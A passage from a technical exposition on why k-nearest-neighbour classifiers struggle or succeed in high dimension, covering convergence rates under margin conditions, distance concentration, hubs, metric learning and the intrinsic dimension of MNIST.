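k-NN rarely disagrees with the Bayes classifier where η(x) is much farther than δ from 1/2. The remaining inputs make up a share of at most C·δ^β, and a disagreement at any of them raises the chance of error by at most 2δ. The excess error is therefore of order δ^(1+β), which is the minimax rate.

For s = 1, and with all constants set to 1, these formulas give the following values:

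| Dataset | k | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 45 | 0.15 |
| Abalone | 4 | 0.50 |
| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | 1 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 1 | 0.99 |

Since η(x) is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2, a δ of 0.5 or more leaves no input where the argument guarantees a correct vote. In 784 dimensions, the second and third neighbours are already so far away in this worst case that averaging over them does more harm than good. (The theory is for two classes; the last row only shows the effect of a larger n.)

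The rate also gives a price for each dimension. To halve the guaranteed excess error, n has to grow by a factor of 2^((2s+d)/(s(1+β))). For s = 1, that means:

| d | No margin condition (β = 0) | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 7 | 512 | 23 |
| 784 | 4 × 10^236 | 2 × 10^118 |

Each added dimension doubles this factor when β = 0 and multiplies it by about 1.4 when β = 1.

With a larger β, each added dimension would require even fewer extra training examples, but β is often limited. Suppose that η is Lipschitz with constant c and passes through 1/2 along a surface in a region where inputs are common. All inputs within a distance t/c of the surface have |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t, and for small t their share of the population is proportional to t, so β cannot exceed 1. A higher β is possible only if inputs are scarce near the surface or if no such surface runs through the data.

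This limits how far the "fast" rates in the title of Audibert and Tsybakov's paper apply to k-NN. k-NN is a plug-in classifier, which means it works by estimating η. Earlier results had suggested that plug-in classifiers generally converge more slowly than methods that search a family of classifiers for the one with the fewest training errors, and that no method could beat a rate of 1/n. Audibert and Tsybakov disproved both conjectures. But the minimax rate is faster than 1/√n, their threshold for "fast", only if 2sβ > d. With s = 1, this requires β > 3.5 in seven dimensions and β > 392 in 784.

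### When k-NN attains the rate

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta note that their bound for k-NN is exactly the minimax rate when α = s/d. Gadat, Klein and Marteau (2014), in *Classification with the Nearest Neighbor Rule in General Finite Dimensional Spaces*, independently proved this for s = 1, where the rate is n^(−(1+β)/(2+d)). Under these conditions no other classifier has a better worst-case rate, so the slow rates in high dimension are not specific to nearest neighbours.

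One of the conditions is that the density has a positive lower limit. Many distributions, including the normal distribution, instead have tails where inputs become ever rarer. The k nearest neighbours of an input in the tail are far away, and η may have changed a great deal by the time the ball around x reaches them. Gadat and colleagues showed that k-NN can still achieve

n^(−(1+β)/(2+β+d))

if k varies with the position of x and if a further assumption limits the tail. This is the rate that a problem with β more dimensions would have if its density did have a lower limit. For β = 1, thin tails cost as much as one extra dimension, which matters in two dimensions (the exponent drops from 0.50 to 0.40) but hardly in 784. The assumption about the tail is necessary. Without it, no classifier has a rate that holds for all the distributions in question, and the worst cases are those in which η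 oscillates in the tail.

The other condition concerns the smoothness s. According to Gadat and colleagues, standard k-NN cannot make use of smoothness above 1, and they point to a variant by Richard Samworth that weights the neighbours unequally. But *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin* (Yang, Shafaei and Lan, 2026) lists a result by Samworth in which ordinary k-NN reaches n^(−2(1+β)/(4+d)), the minimax rate for s = 2. These statements can both be true if the density of inputs is also smooth. Neighbours on opposite sides of x then occur about equally often, so a steady slope in η raises the label probability on one side by about as much as it lowers it on the other. Even with this extra smoothness, halving the excess error in 784 dimensions with β = 1 would take about 10^59 times the data.

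### If the label probability stays away from 1/2

An assumption often called the Massart margin appears to avoid this problem. It says that no input has η(x) within some distance Δ* of 1/2, which is plausible for clearly written digits because few images are equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. Under this assumption, the share of inputs on which k-NN differs from the Bayes classifier falls exponentially in n.

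Chaudhuri and Dasgupta give the constant in this result explicitly. With k = (n/2) × (Δ*/2L)^(1/α), the share of disagreements is at most 2e^(−C₀n), except with an equally small probability over the draw of the training set, where

C₀ = (Δ*)^(2+1/α) / (8(2L)^(1/α)).

Here L and α come from the bound L·p^α on the drift in η within a ball of mass p. Neither n nor d appears to slow the exponential down, but substituting α = s/d gives

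C₀ = ((Δ*)² / 8) × (Δ*/2L)^(d/s).

The last factor is the mass of a ball in which the average of η is sure to be within Δ*/2 of η's value at the centre. Only training points in that ball are safe to use for the vote, and the share of the training set inside it shrinks exponentially as d grows.

L cannot be small enough to prevent this. A ball that contains the whole population has mass 1, and for at least one of the two classes the average of η over that ball differs from η(x) by Δ* or more. So L is at least Δ*, and Δ*/2L is at most 1/2. Since Δ* is also at most 1/2, C₀ is at most 2^(−d/s)/32. With s = 1, getting the bound below 5% takes at least 118 × 2^d examples, which is about 470 in two dimensions, 15,000 in seven and 10^238 in 784. Each added dimension at least doubles the number of examples needed, as it did without the gap.

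The grid example shows the same dependence on dimension, so the dependence is not just the result of a wasteful proof. All labels there are certain, so the gap around 1/2 is as wide as it can be. With K = (c + 1)^d grid points, the error of 1-NN averaged over the coin tosses is ½(1 − 1/K)^n, or roughly ½e^(−n/K). The error falls exponentially in n, but the rate constant, 1/K, falls exponentially in d. For c = 2 and seven dimensions, K is 2,187, and the average error is about 40% with 500 examples and 0.05% with 15,000. The exponential decline starts to matter only when n is comparable to the number of grid points.

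### Between polynomial and exponential rates

A complete gap is a strong assumption, because a single ambiguous region, however rare, violates it. Yang, Shafaei and Lan introduced a weaker condition, which they call the Boltzmann margin after a formula of similar shape in physics. It allows inputs arbitrarily close to η = 1/2 but requires them to become rare very fast:

share of inputs with |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t is at most A × exp(−γ·t^(−b)),

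for some positive constants A, γ and b. With b = 1, γ = 1 and A = 7.4, at most 0.03% of inputs may have η(x) within 0.1 of 1/2. Under the ordinary margin condition with β = 1 and C = 2, the limit would be 20%.

They prove that the excess error of k-NN is then at most

(2 + A) × exp(−C_γ × n^(b/(b+2+d/s)))

for large enough n, when k grows as n^((b+2)/(b+2+d/s)). C_γ is a constant no larger than γ. As b increases, the power of n approaches 1 and the rate approaches the exponential one. At any finite b it is slower than exponential but eventually faster than any fixed power of n. (In the paper, d is a form of intrinsic dimension, which equals the raw dimension when the data fill the cube.)

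The dimension enters all three kinds of rate, though in different places:

| Inputs near η(x) = 1/2 | Excess error of k-NN | Effect of a larger d |
|---|---|---|
| Share at most C·t^β | n^(−s(1+β)/(2s+d)) | Lowers the power of n |
| Share at most A·exp(−γt^(−b)) | exp(−C_γ·n^(b/(b+2+d/s))) | Lowers the power of n inside the exponential |
| None within Δ* | exp(−C₀n) | Lowers C₀ exponentially |

With s = 1 and b = 1, the power of n inside the exponential is 0.2 in two dimensions, 0.1 in seven and 0.0013 in 784. The bound is also uninformative unless n is large enough. Every η(x) is within 1/2 of 1/2, so by the condition with t = 1/2, A must be at least exp(γ·2^b). The bound can therefore be below 1 only if n is greater than 2^(b+2+d/s). For the same s and b, n must exceed 32 in two dimensions, 1,024 in seven and about 10^237 in 784.

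The paper's experiments fit the theory but do not test the effect of dimension, because their inputs are one-dimensional. The experimenters drew 1,000 points from distributions with η(x) = x and a density that thins out near 1/2, set aside a quarter for testing, and trained k-NN on samples of varying size from the rest. The curves of excess error, plotted on a logarithmic scale, became straighter as b increased, which means the decline came closer to exponential.

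Yang, Shafaei and Lan also argue that the ordinary margin condition produces near-exponential rates over a limited range of n, which would be useful for small training sets. But the bound they give for this is above 1 throughout that range, so it doesn't restrict the error rate, which can never exceed 1. Even at the upper end of the range, the exponential factor has fallen only to C/A, where C is the constant in the ordinary margin condition and is at least 1. If the factor in front is 2 + A, as in their main theorem, the product is still above C.

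A 2025 result by Pengkun Yang and Jingzhao Zhang may matter more for MNIST. They proved that the rate of k-NN can differ between ranges of n, and that for d > 10 and n ≤ d² the excess error can fall as d × n^(−3/4), with k growing as n^(3/4). In this rate, the dimension multiplies the error instead of shrinking the power of n. For 784 pixels, d² is about 615,000, so both MNIST training sets are within the range. Ignoring constants, d × n^(−3/4) is 2.6 for 2,000 images, which guarantees nothing, but 0.2 for 60,000. The grid example has an error above 1/4 throughout this range even when c is only 2, so this rate cannot hold for every distribution with a smooth η and must depend on the inputs being distributed more favourably.

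The grid is hard because it contains exponentially many separate places, each with its own label. Data with fewer such places can be much easier to classify at the same dimension. Chen and Shah describe guarantees for forecasting time series, recommending products and finding organs in medical images. These guarantees depend on the number of clusters and the amount of noise in the data rather than on the smoothness of η. They require the clusters to be far enough apart that noise rarely makes a point appear to belong to another cluster. Suppose the data form 20 equally common clusters, each with a single label, and any two points in the same cluster are closer together than points in different clusters. 1-NN is then correct on every input whose cluster occurs in the training set. With 200 training examples, the chance that at least one cluster is missing is less than 0.1%, whether the points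 have two coordinates or 784.

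## Why distances lose contrast in high dimension, and what a better distance restores

The 20 clusters are easy for 1-NN because it can separate them by distance. When many coordinates vary independently, all training points tend to lie at nearly the same distance from a new input, which is called distance concentration. This is a separate problem from the growing distance to the nearest neighbour, because it concerns how that distance compares with the others.

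### Independent coordinates

If two points are drawn at random from the d-dimensional unit cube, with all coordinates independent and uniform, the squared difference in each coordinate has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. The squared distance is the sum of d such terms, so its mean is d/6 and its standard deviation is √(7d/180), or about 0.2√d. The standard deviation grows only like √d, while the mean grows like d, because independent deviations partly cancel. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is therefore about 1.18/√d.

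| Dimension d | Mean squared distance | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 784 | 130.7 | 5.5 | 0.04 |

With 2,000 uniform points in 784 dimensions, the nearest to a typical input is about 10.7 away and the farthest about 12.2. With 60,000 points, the nearest is still about 10.5 away.

Distances lose contrast well before 784 dimensions. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues simulated a million uniform points and compared the distances to the farthest and nearest points for 1,000 query points. In one dimension, the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far away as the nearest. That ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller in 10 dimensions, and only 4 in 20 dimensions.

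### When distances concentrate and when they do not

Real coordinates are rarely independent, so Beyer and colleagues looked for a more general condition. Let D be the distance from a random query to a random data point. Their theorem holds if, for some fixed p > 0,

Var(D^p) / (E[D^p])² → 0

as the dimension grows. Then, for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest of n data points is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest tends to 1.

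The proof is short. D^p divided by its mean has mean 1, and by assumption its variance tends to 0 as the dimension grows, so any single distance is very probably close to the typical distance. Because n is fixed, all n distances are very probably close to it at once, including the smallest and the largest.

The theorem holds for any number of points n, provided n stays fixed as the dimension grows. Beyer and colleagues note that if the data are random corners of a d-dimensional cube, nearest neighbours become meaningful again once n is close to the number of corners, 2^d. The same example shows that low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee contrast between distances, because a set of isolated corners has dimension zero by some definitions, yet its distances concentrate even faster than those of uniformly distributed points.

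Many kinds of dependent data also satisfy the condition. In one of the paper's simulations, each coordinate was half the previous one plus a new random term with a larger range, and contrast fell almost exactly as it did for independent coordinates. The condition also holds for independent normal coordinates with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but distances concentrate slowly in that case. At 784 coordinates, the spread of the squared distance is still about 25% of its mean, six times the ratio for the uniform cube.

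Adding coordinates does not reduce contrast when all coordinates are copies of one another, since the data then lie on a line. The same is true when every coordinate is a mixture of the same two random numbers. In the simulation of that case, contrast stayed at the level of two-dimensional data however many coordinates there were.

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved a converse, that if distances concentrate, the ratio in the condition must tend to zero. Contrast therefore survives whenever the ratio does not tend to zero. They assume a sample large enough for the mean of D^p to lie between its smallest and largest values. The proof also needs an unstated assumption to rule out extremely rare, enormous distances, which could keep the variance high without appearing in a sample of fixed size. Data built from normal or bounded variables, as in their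 examples, do not have this problem.

Their main examples are latent factor models, in which a few hidden quantities drive many measurements:

x_i = a_i1·y_1 + … + a_iL·y_L + noise.

Here y_1 to y_L are the hidden factors, and the numbers a_il determine how strongly each factor affects coordinate i. Suppose a single factor follows a standard normal distribution, a fraction f of the coordinates equal this factor plus noise of variance 1, and the rest are only noise. As the dimension grows, the ratio for squared distances tends to 2f²/(1 + f)². This limit is 0.5 if every coordinate contains the factor, 0.017 if one in ten does, and 0.0002 if one in a hundred does. Distances therefore keep their contrast only if the number of coordinates containing the factor grows in proportion to the dimension.

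Durrant and Kabán also argue that the number of factors need not be small. In one simulation they increased it along with the dimension, up to 1,000 factors, and distances did not concentrate. But they had drawn all the coefficients between 0 and 3, so every coordinate rose and fell with the sum of the factors. That sum accounts for about 75% of the variance, which makes the data closer to one-dimensional than the number of factors suggests. When they made the factors' coefficient vectors perpendicular, distances did concentrate.

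For normally distributed data with variances λ_1, …, λ_d along the principal axes, the variance of squared distances divided by the square of their mean is 2Σλ_i²/(Σλ_i)². This ratio equals 2/d when all the variances are equal, and it stays above 1 in any dimension if one direction has 75% of the total variance.

### Contrast in real data

Beyer and colleagues examined about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers that summarise its colours. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images were no more than three times as far from the query as the nearest image. Contrast was therefore far lower than in two or three dimensions, but it hadn't disappeared.

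Durrant and Kabán compared gene activity data with text collections, both of which have thousands of coordinates. In a set of 25 tumour samples with 9,857 measurements each, which earlier work had called "anti-learnable", half of the other samples always lay within 1.29 times the distance to the nearest one (1.67 times the squared distance). For 42 brain tumour samples, the squared factor was at most 2.33, and k-NN had an error of 29.7% on them in an earlier comparison. Distances in the text collections were much more spread out, even in one with 13,649 coordinates. They suggest that most words carry information about a document's subject, while most genes are unrelated to a given disease.

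This evidence is weaker than it looks. The gene datasets had between 25 and 72 samples, while the largest text collection had 1,740 documents, and a larger sample brings the nearest neighbour closer. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between classes instead of copying neighbours' labels, had an error of 28.3% on the brain tumours, so the difficulty there was hardly specific to nearest neighbours.

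### Classes that stay apart

A nearest-neighbour classifier can work without contrast among all distances, as long as the nearest training points have the right label. In a tight cluster with a single label, the choice of the nearest point may be almost arbitrary, but every choice gives the same label. Beyer and colleagues add that the query must be guaranteed to land in a cluster. If it can fall outside every cluster, the choice of the nearest cluster becomes as arbitrary as the choice of the nearest point.

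Classes can remain separate in this way even if they are not tight. Suppose both classes have independent normal coordinates with variance 1 in d dimensions, and their means differ by 0.5 in every coordinate. Two points of the same class have an average squared distance of 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). For points of different classes, the average is 0.25d higher, and this gap grows faster with d than the standard deviation does. In 784 dimensions the gap is 196 and the standard deviation is 79, and with 1,000 training points per class 1-NN almost never makes a mistake. Yet typical distances within and between classes are 39.6 and 42.0, only 6% apart.

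Distance concentration makes this possible because it leaves so little noise in the distances that a 6% difference is reliable. High dimension helps here because every added coordinate carries some information about the class.

### One useful coordinate and many useless ones

Suppose only one coordinate differs between the classes. It is 0 for every input with label 0 and g for every input with label 1, so the Bayes error is zero. The other m coordinates are independent normal noise with variance 1, distributed identically in both classes.

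The squared distance between two inputs of the same class is then pure noise, with a mean of 2m and a standard deviation of √(8m). For inputs of different classes it is higher by g². When a single pair of distances is compared, the noise exceeds the gap once √(8m) > g², or

m > g⁴/8.

When the gap g is 5, which is five times the standard deviation of each noise coordinate, this happens at 79 noise coordinates. Doubling the gap allows 16 times as many.

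1-NN holds out somewhat longer, because it uses the closest of many training points and the extremes of a large sample vary less than single distances. With g = 5 and 1,000 training points per class, its approximate error is:

| Noise coordinates m | Squared gap g² | Noise √(8m) | 1-NN error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 9 | below 0.1% |
| 100 | 25 | 28 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 89 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 25 | 283 | 41% |

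More data helps very little, because the advantage from picking the closest of n points grows only as √(ln n). If the number of noise coordinates rose from 1,000 to 4,000, keeping the error at 23% would require hundreds of billions of training points per class instead of 1,000.

A larger k helps much more. With 1,000 noise coordinates, about 69% of the 51 closest training points have the right label, so a vote among them is wrong for well under 1% of inputs. The noise brings more points with the wrong label into the neighbourhood, but the average of η there is still on the correct side of 1/2. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's theory favours a large k in this situation. As m grows further with n fixed, the majority shrinks towards an even split and voting fails too.

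Other classifiers face the same limit. Replying to referees about a 2005 paper on data with few examples and very many dimensions, the statistician Peter Hall remarked that any conventional classifier degenerates if the difference between class means is too small relative to the dimension.

### Classes with unequal spread

*Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* (Hall, Marron and Neeman, 2005) studied what happens when the dimension goes to infinity and the number of examples stays fixed. The examples then tend to lie at the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle, in which all corners are equally far apart.

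Two classes with different spreads form simplices of different sizes, and 1-NN can then fail completely. Let the coordinates have variance σ² in one class and τ² in the other, with τ larger than σ, and let the means differ by μ in every coordinate. In high dimension, the squared distances divided by d settle near these values:

| Pair of points | Squared distance divided by d | With σ = 1, τ = 2, μ = 1 |
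|---|---|---|
| Both in the narrow class | 2σ² | 2 |
| One in each class | σ² + τ² + μ² | 6 |
| Both in the wide class | 2τ² | 8 |

An input from the wide class is closer to the narrow class than to its own whenever μ² < τ² − σ². With the values in the last column and 784 dimensions, 1-NN assigns nearly every input to the narrow class, so it is wrong on about half of all inputs if the classes are equally common. Yet the distance from the centre alone would identify the class almost perfectly. A moderately larger k doesn't help, because nearly all the closest training points belong to the narrow class.

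Ghosh, Ghoshal and Banerjee (2024), in *On High-dimensional Modifications Of The Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, also find that the classifier does especially badly when examples are few and the classes' difference in scale outweighs their difference in location. In the example above, subtracting half the average squared distance within the training point's class from each squared distance corrects the problem. For an input from the wide class, the values become 6 − 1 = 5 to the narrow class and 8 − 4 = 4 to its own. For an input from the narrow class, they become 1 to its own class and 2 to the wide class. The input's own class is now closer by μ² in both cases.

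### Hubs

High dimension also makes some training points near neighbours of far more inputs than other training points are. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) count how many times each point in a dataset is among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always k, but in high dimension a few points, called hubs, have very high counts and many have counts near zero.

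They measured this with skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and rises as the right tail gets longer. For 10,000 random points and k = 5, they found:

| Dimension | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

Expanding the squared distance shows why hubs form. If positions are measured from the centre of the data, the squared distance between a training point x and a query q is

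‖x − q‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖q‖² − 2x·q.

The squared distance from a query q to a training point x is ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2q·x. For a given query, ‖q‖² is the same for every training point. The term ‖x‖² doesn't depend on the query and is smaller near the centre, so points there have an advantage with every query. In low dimension this hardly matters, because a query near the edge has plenty of neighbours near the same edge. In high dimension all training points are about equally far from the query, so a small advantage can decide which is nearest. The term ‖x‖² contributes about a sixth of the variance in a query's squared distances for uniform data and about a third for normal data, which is consistent with the stronger hubs in the normal case.

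Two other findings support this explanation. Mathematicians had already proved that on a torus, which has no centre, the counts for k = 1 approach a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so no hubs appear. Radovanović and colleagues also found no hubs in normal data when they used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

Hubs are weaker in real data than you would expect from the number of features. Skewness tended to rise with dimension across 50 datasets, with a correlation of 0.62. For k = 10, it was only 0.28 for Abalone, which had eight features in this experiment, and 1.13 for Isolet1, which had 617. But Isolet1 was still less skewed than uniform random data with 20 dimensions, and its estimated intrinsic dimension was only about 14.

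A hub with the wrong label can cause many errors. But if training points are mislabelled at random, hubs don't raise the expected number of wrong labels that 1-NN copies, because the average count is still 1. They make the error vary more from one training set to another, because the mislabelled points may include a hub or may all be points that are never a nearest neighbour.

### The cost of finding neighbours

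People also use "curse of dimensionality" for the difficulty of finding neighbours quickly, which is a different problem from the accuracy of the labels they supply. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* calls these the performance and the quality of the search. A plain scan through the training set always finds the exact neighbours, but for the full MNIST training set it takes 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million, squared differences per test image. This computation slows k-NN but does not change its output.

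For larger collections, engineers build indexes meant to avoid looking at every point, but these work poorly in high dimension. Beyer and colleagues concluded from published results that a plain scan often beat the specialised indexes of the time at only ten dimensions. It is still unclear whether this is unavoidable. Pestov (2011), in *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse of dimensionality?*, discusses a conjecture that no index of reasonable size can guarantee fast, exact search when the number of points n grows faster than any power of the dimension d but slower than exponentially in d. At the time, mathematicians had proved it only for particular kinds of index.

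Approximate search is faster than exact search, but it may return any k points within 1 + c times the distance to the true k-th neighbour, for some tolerance c. Pestov proved that a classifier that votes among these points is still consistent if the inputs have a density and k grows faster than log n but slower than n. This holds even if an adversary chooses which of the permitted points to return.

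At a given n, however, the tolerance can make the search less selective. Enlarging a ball's radius by a factor of 1 + c multiplies its volume by (1 + c)^d. Pestov set k = 20 and c = 0.5 and counted the points within the larger radius. On a real dataset of low intrinsic dimension there were 60 on average, but for normal data in 14 dimensions there were 1,742. The search could then return an almost arbitrary selection of them. The number of examples would have to increase exponentially with dimension to keep the classifier consistent.

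Another of Pestov's results shows that k-NN can be consistent even with a poorly chosen distance. One can write two coordinates between 0 and 1 in binary and interleave their digits to form a single number. Up to minor technicalities, this loses no information, so k-NN on these numbers still reaches the Bayes error as the training set grows. The same method works for 784 coordinates. But points that were close together may end up far apart, and the theorem gives no bound on how many examples k-NN would then need.

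### Learning a distance

In the example with one useful coordinate, giving the noise less weight helps. Multiplying every noise coordinate by w < 1 before computing the distance multiplies the noise in the squared distance by w² and leaves the gap unchanged. k-NN can then tolerate 1/w⁴ times as many noise coordinates, which is 16 times as many for w = 0.5 and 10,000 times as many for w = 0.1.

Metric learning finds such weights from labelled examples. The most common form replaces the Euclidean distance by

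D(x, x′) = ‖A(x − x′)‖,

where A is a matrix. A diagonal A reweights the coordinates, and a general A can also combine them. Statisticians call this a Mahalanobis distance.

Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) is one method for choosing A. 1-NN's error on the training points changes in jumps as A changes, so it is hard to minimise directly. For each training point i, NCA instead picks another training point j at random, with probability proportional to exp(−D(x_i, x_j)²), so closer points are more likely to be picked. It then adjusts A step by step to raise the average probability that i and j have the same label.

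Take four training points: (0, 0) and (0, 2) with label 0, and (1, 0) and (1, 2) with label 1. Only the first coordinate matters, but under the Euclidean distance every point's nearest neighbour has the wrong label. Let u and v be the weights of the two squared coordinate differences. From (0, 0), the squared distances are 4v to the point with the same label, and u and u + 4v to the others. The probability of picking the right label is therefore

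P = e^(−4v) / (e^(−4v) + e^(−u) + e^(−u−4v)),

and by symmetry it is the same for all four points. With equal weights, u = v = 1, it is only 0.05. At that point P rises by 0.04 per unit increase in u and falls by 0.17 per unit increase in v, so NCA raises the first weight and lowers the second. At u = 4 and v = 0.1, P is 0.96 and every nearest neighbour has the right label.

Learning a distance can take far fewer examples than overcoming the noise by adding training data. With one useful coordinate, a gap of 5 and 10,000 noise coordinates, comparing the class averages of five examples per class is usually enough to find the useful coordinate, because chance differences between the averages of the noise coordinates rarely exceed 3. The number of examples needed for this comparison grows only with the logarithm of the number of noise coordinates.

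This example is unusually easy because the classes differ in the average of a single coordinate. If the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, each coordinate's average can be identical in both classes, and comparing the averages reveals no difference. A general A can also overfit. For 784 pixels, the distance it defines has 307,720 free parameters, so 2,000 training images could easily lead to a distance that suits only those images. Testing the new distance therefore requires examples that were not used to choose it.

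### Learned features

A matrix can only stretch, rotate and combine coordinates. A neural network φ can replace the matrix and compute more general functions. It turns each input x into a list of features φ(x), and k-NN then uses the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′). Siamese networks, which Chen and Shah mention, apply the same network to two inputs and learn to place similar pairs close together. ModernNCA, a recent method for tabular data, combines NCA's idea with a neural network.

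Chen and Shah also interpret random forests and boosted decision trees as nearest-neighbour methods with a learned distance. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by testing one coordinate at a time. Two inputs count as close if many trees put them in the same group. Since training selects tests that help predict the label, a coordinate of pure noise has little influence on which inputs count as neighbours.

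A network can also learn features without labels, as self-supervised image models such as Meta's DINOv3 do. A common technique is to crop or recolour the same photograph in two ways and train the network to give both versions similar features. This removes variation that the designers consider irrelevant, such as small changes of position or colour. Whether this helps k-NN depends on the task. Ignoring colour is useful for telling cats from dogs but harmful for telling ripe fruit from unripe.

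Good feature vectors can have many coordinates. Those of image models often have hundreds or thousands, which can match or exceed the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The accuracy of k-NN depends on whether inputs with the same label lie close together under the new distance. Features cannot lower the Bayes error, because φ(x) contains no information about the label that x lacks, but they can raise it by discarding information about the label.

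The scale of the features also affects k-NN, as it did with the shellfish weights. It need not affect a linear classifier, because multiplying a feature by 100 and dividing the classifier's weight for that feature by 100 leaves the predictions exactly the same. Two sets of features can therefore work equally well for a linear classifier but very differently for k-NN.

High k-NN accuracy on learned features is therefore weak evidence about the original claim that nearest neighbours need a large training set relative to the dimension. The network may have learned its distance from far more images than the n labelled examples that vote, and a fair comparison with k-NN on raw pixels would count those images too. Learned features are less necessary for MNIST than for most image datasets, because handwritten digits vary in relatively few ways and researchers have designed distances specifically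 for them.

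## Why raw MNIST is easier than 784 dimensions suggest

The 784 pixels of an MNIST image do not vary independently. The accuracy of k-NN depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data rather than the number of coordinates, as with the Halfmoon points padded with zeros. Researchers estimate this dimension from the distances between neighbours.

### Estimating a dimension from distances

If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional region, the number within distance r of an input x grows like r^d. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into an estimator. Let T_j be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour. If the density is constant out to distance T_k, each of the k − 1 closer neighbours lies within a fraction u of that distance with probability u^d. The average of ln(T_k/T_j) is then 1/d, and inverting the observed average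 gives

estimated dimension at x = (k − 1) / (ln(T_k/T_1) + ln(T_k/T_2) + … + ln(T_k/T_(k−1))).

For example, neighbours at distances 6.0, 6.6, 7.0 and 7.3 give an estimated dimension of 3/(0.196 + 0.101 + 0.042) = 8.9. Neighbours at 2.0, 4.0, 6.0 and 7.3 give only 1.4. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension.

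An estimate at a single point is very noisy, so it has to be combined with the estimates at other points. Simply averaging them gives too high a value, because each is on average (k − 1)/(k − 2) times the true dimension, or twice the true dimension for k = 3. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed averaging the inverses of the estimates and then inverting the result. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this version to several image collections:

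| Dataset | Numbers per image | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in many more categories. All the dimension estimates are far below the number of pixel values, but the estimate for MNIST nearly doubles between k = 3 and k = 20.

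To see which k to trust, Pope and colleagues used images whose dimension they could control. They took a neural network that generates pictures of dogs from a list of 128 numbers, and let only some of these numbers vary. The count of varying numbers is an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension of the pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the estimates were:

| Varying numbers | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
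|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

If we interpolate in this table, all four MNIST estimates correspond to about 9 or 10 varying numbers, and the CIFAR-10 estimates to between 23 and 29. This is only a rough calibration, because the table is based on generated images of dogs rather than digits, and MNIST has six times as many images.

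The last row shows how the estimate depends on n. In high dimension, 10,000 points are so far apart that a ball reaching even a few neighbours extends past the edge of the data. The number of points inside then grows more slowly than r^d, so the estimate is too low. This underestimate matters less at the dimensions estimated for MNIST. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation via Nearest Constrained Subspace Classifier* (2020) reports an average dimension of 8 over the ten digits, using 600 images of each. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports 9.0 for the digit 1, using 6,742 images. A single digit should vary in fewer ways than all ten together, so these values are consistent with the estimates for the whole dataset.

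Other estimators give different values, sometimes very different ones. On the same images of the digit 1, eight methods gave values from 7.9 to 84.7, though six of them were between 7.9 and 13. TwoNN, which uses only the distances to the first and second neighbours, estimated 15 for all of MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, reversing their order. Pope and colleagues give little weight to this result because TwoNN severely overestimated the dimension of their generated images.

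For k-NN, the most relevant measure is how quickly the nearest neighbour gets closer as the training set grows. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2019) measured this by drawing random subsets of different sizes and averaging each image's distance to its nearest neighbour. If that distance falls like n^(−1/d), the slope gives an effective dimension d. MNIST behaved like random points on a 15-dimensional sphere, and CIFAR-10 like points on a 35-dimensional one. A range of 13 to 15 for MNIST is therefore reasonable for what follows, though the true value may be somewhat lower.

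### Error rates that follow the intrinsic dimension

A low intrinsic dimension helps k-NN without any change to the method. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved this for regression, where the prediction is the average of the neighbours' values. Estimating η(x) by the share of 1s among the neighbours is a special case. He assumed that the target function is Lipschitz and that shrinking a ball around x to a fraction ε of its radius leaves at least ε^d/C of its probability mass, where C is a constant and d is the dimension near x, not the number of coordinates. The ball that holds k/n of the mass then has a radius of order (k/n)^(1/d). With a suitable k, the squared error falls like n^(−2/(2+d)), up to logarithmic factors.

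The dimension may differ from one input to another, and k-NN benefits wherever it is low. Kpotufe also gives a way to choose k separately at each input without estimating the dimension, by balancing 1/k against the squared distance to the k-th neighbour. But the neighbours have to be close enough for the local dimension to apply. For example, points sampled from a curve that winds tightly back and forth across a square look two-dimensional until the sample is dense enough that a point's nearest neighbours lie on the same stretch of the curve instead of adjacent ones.

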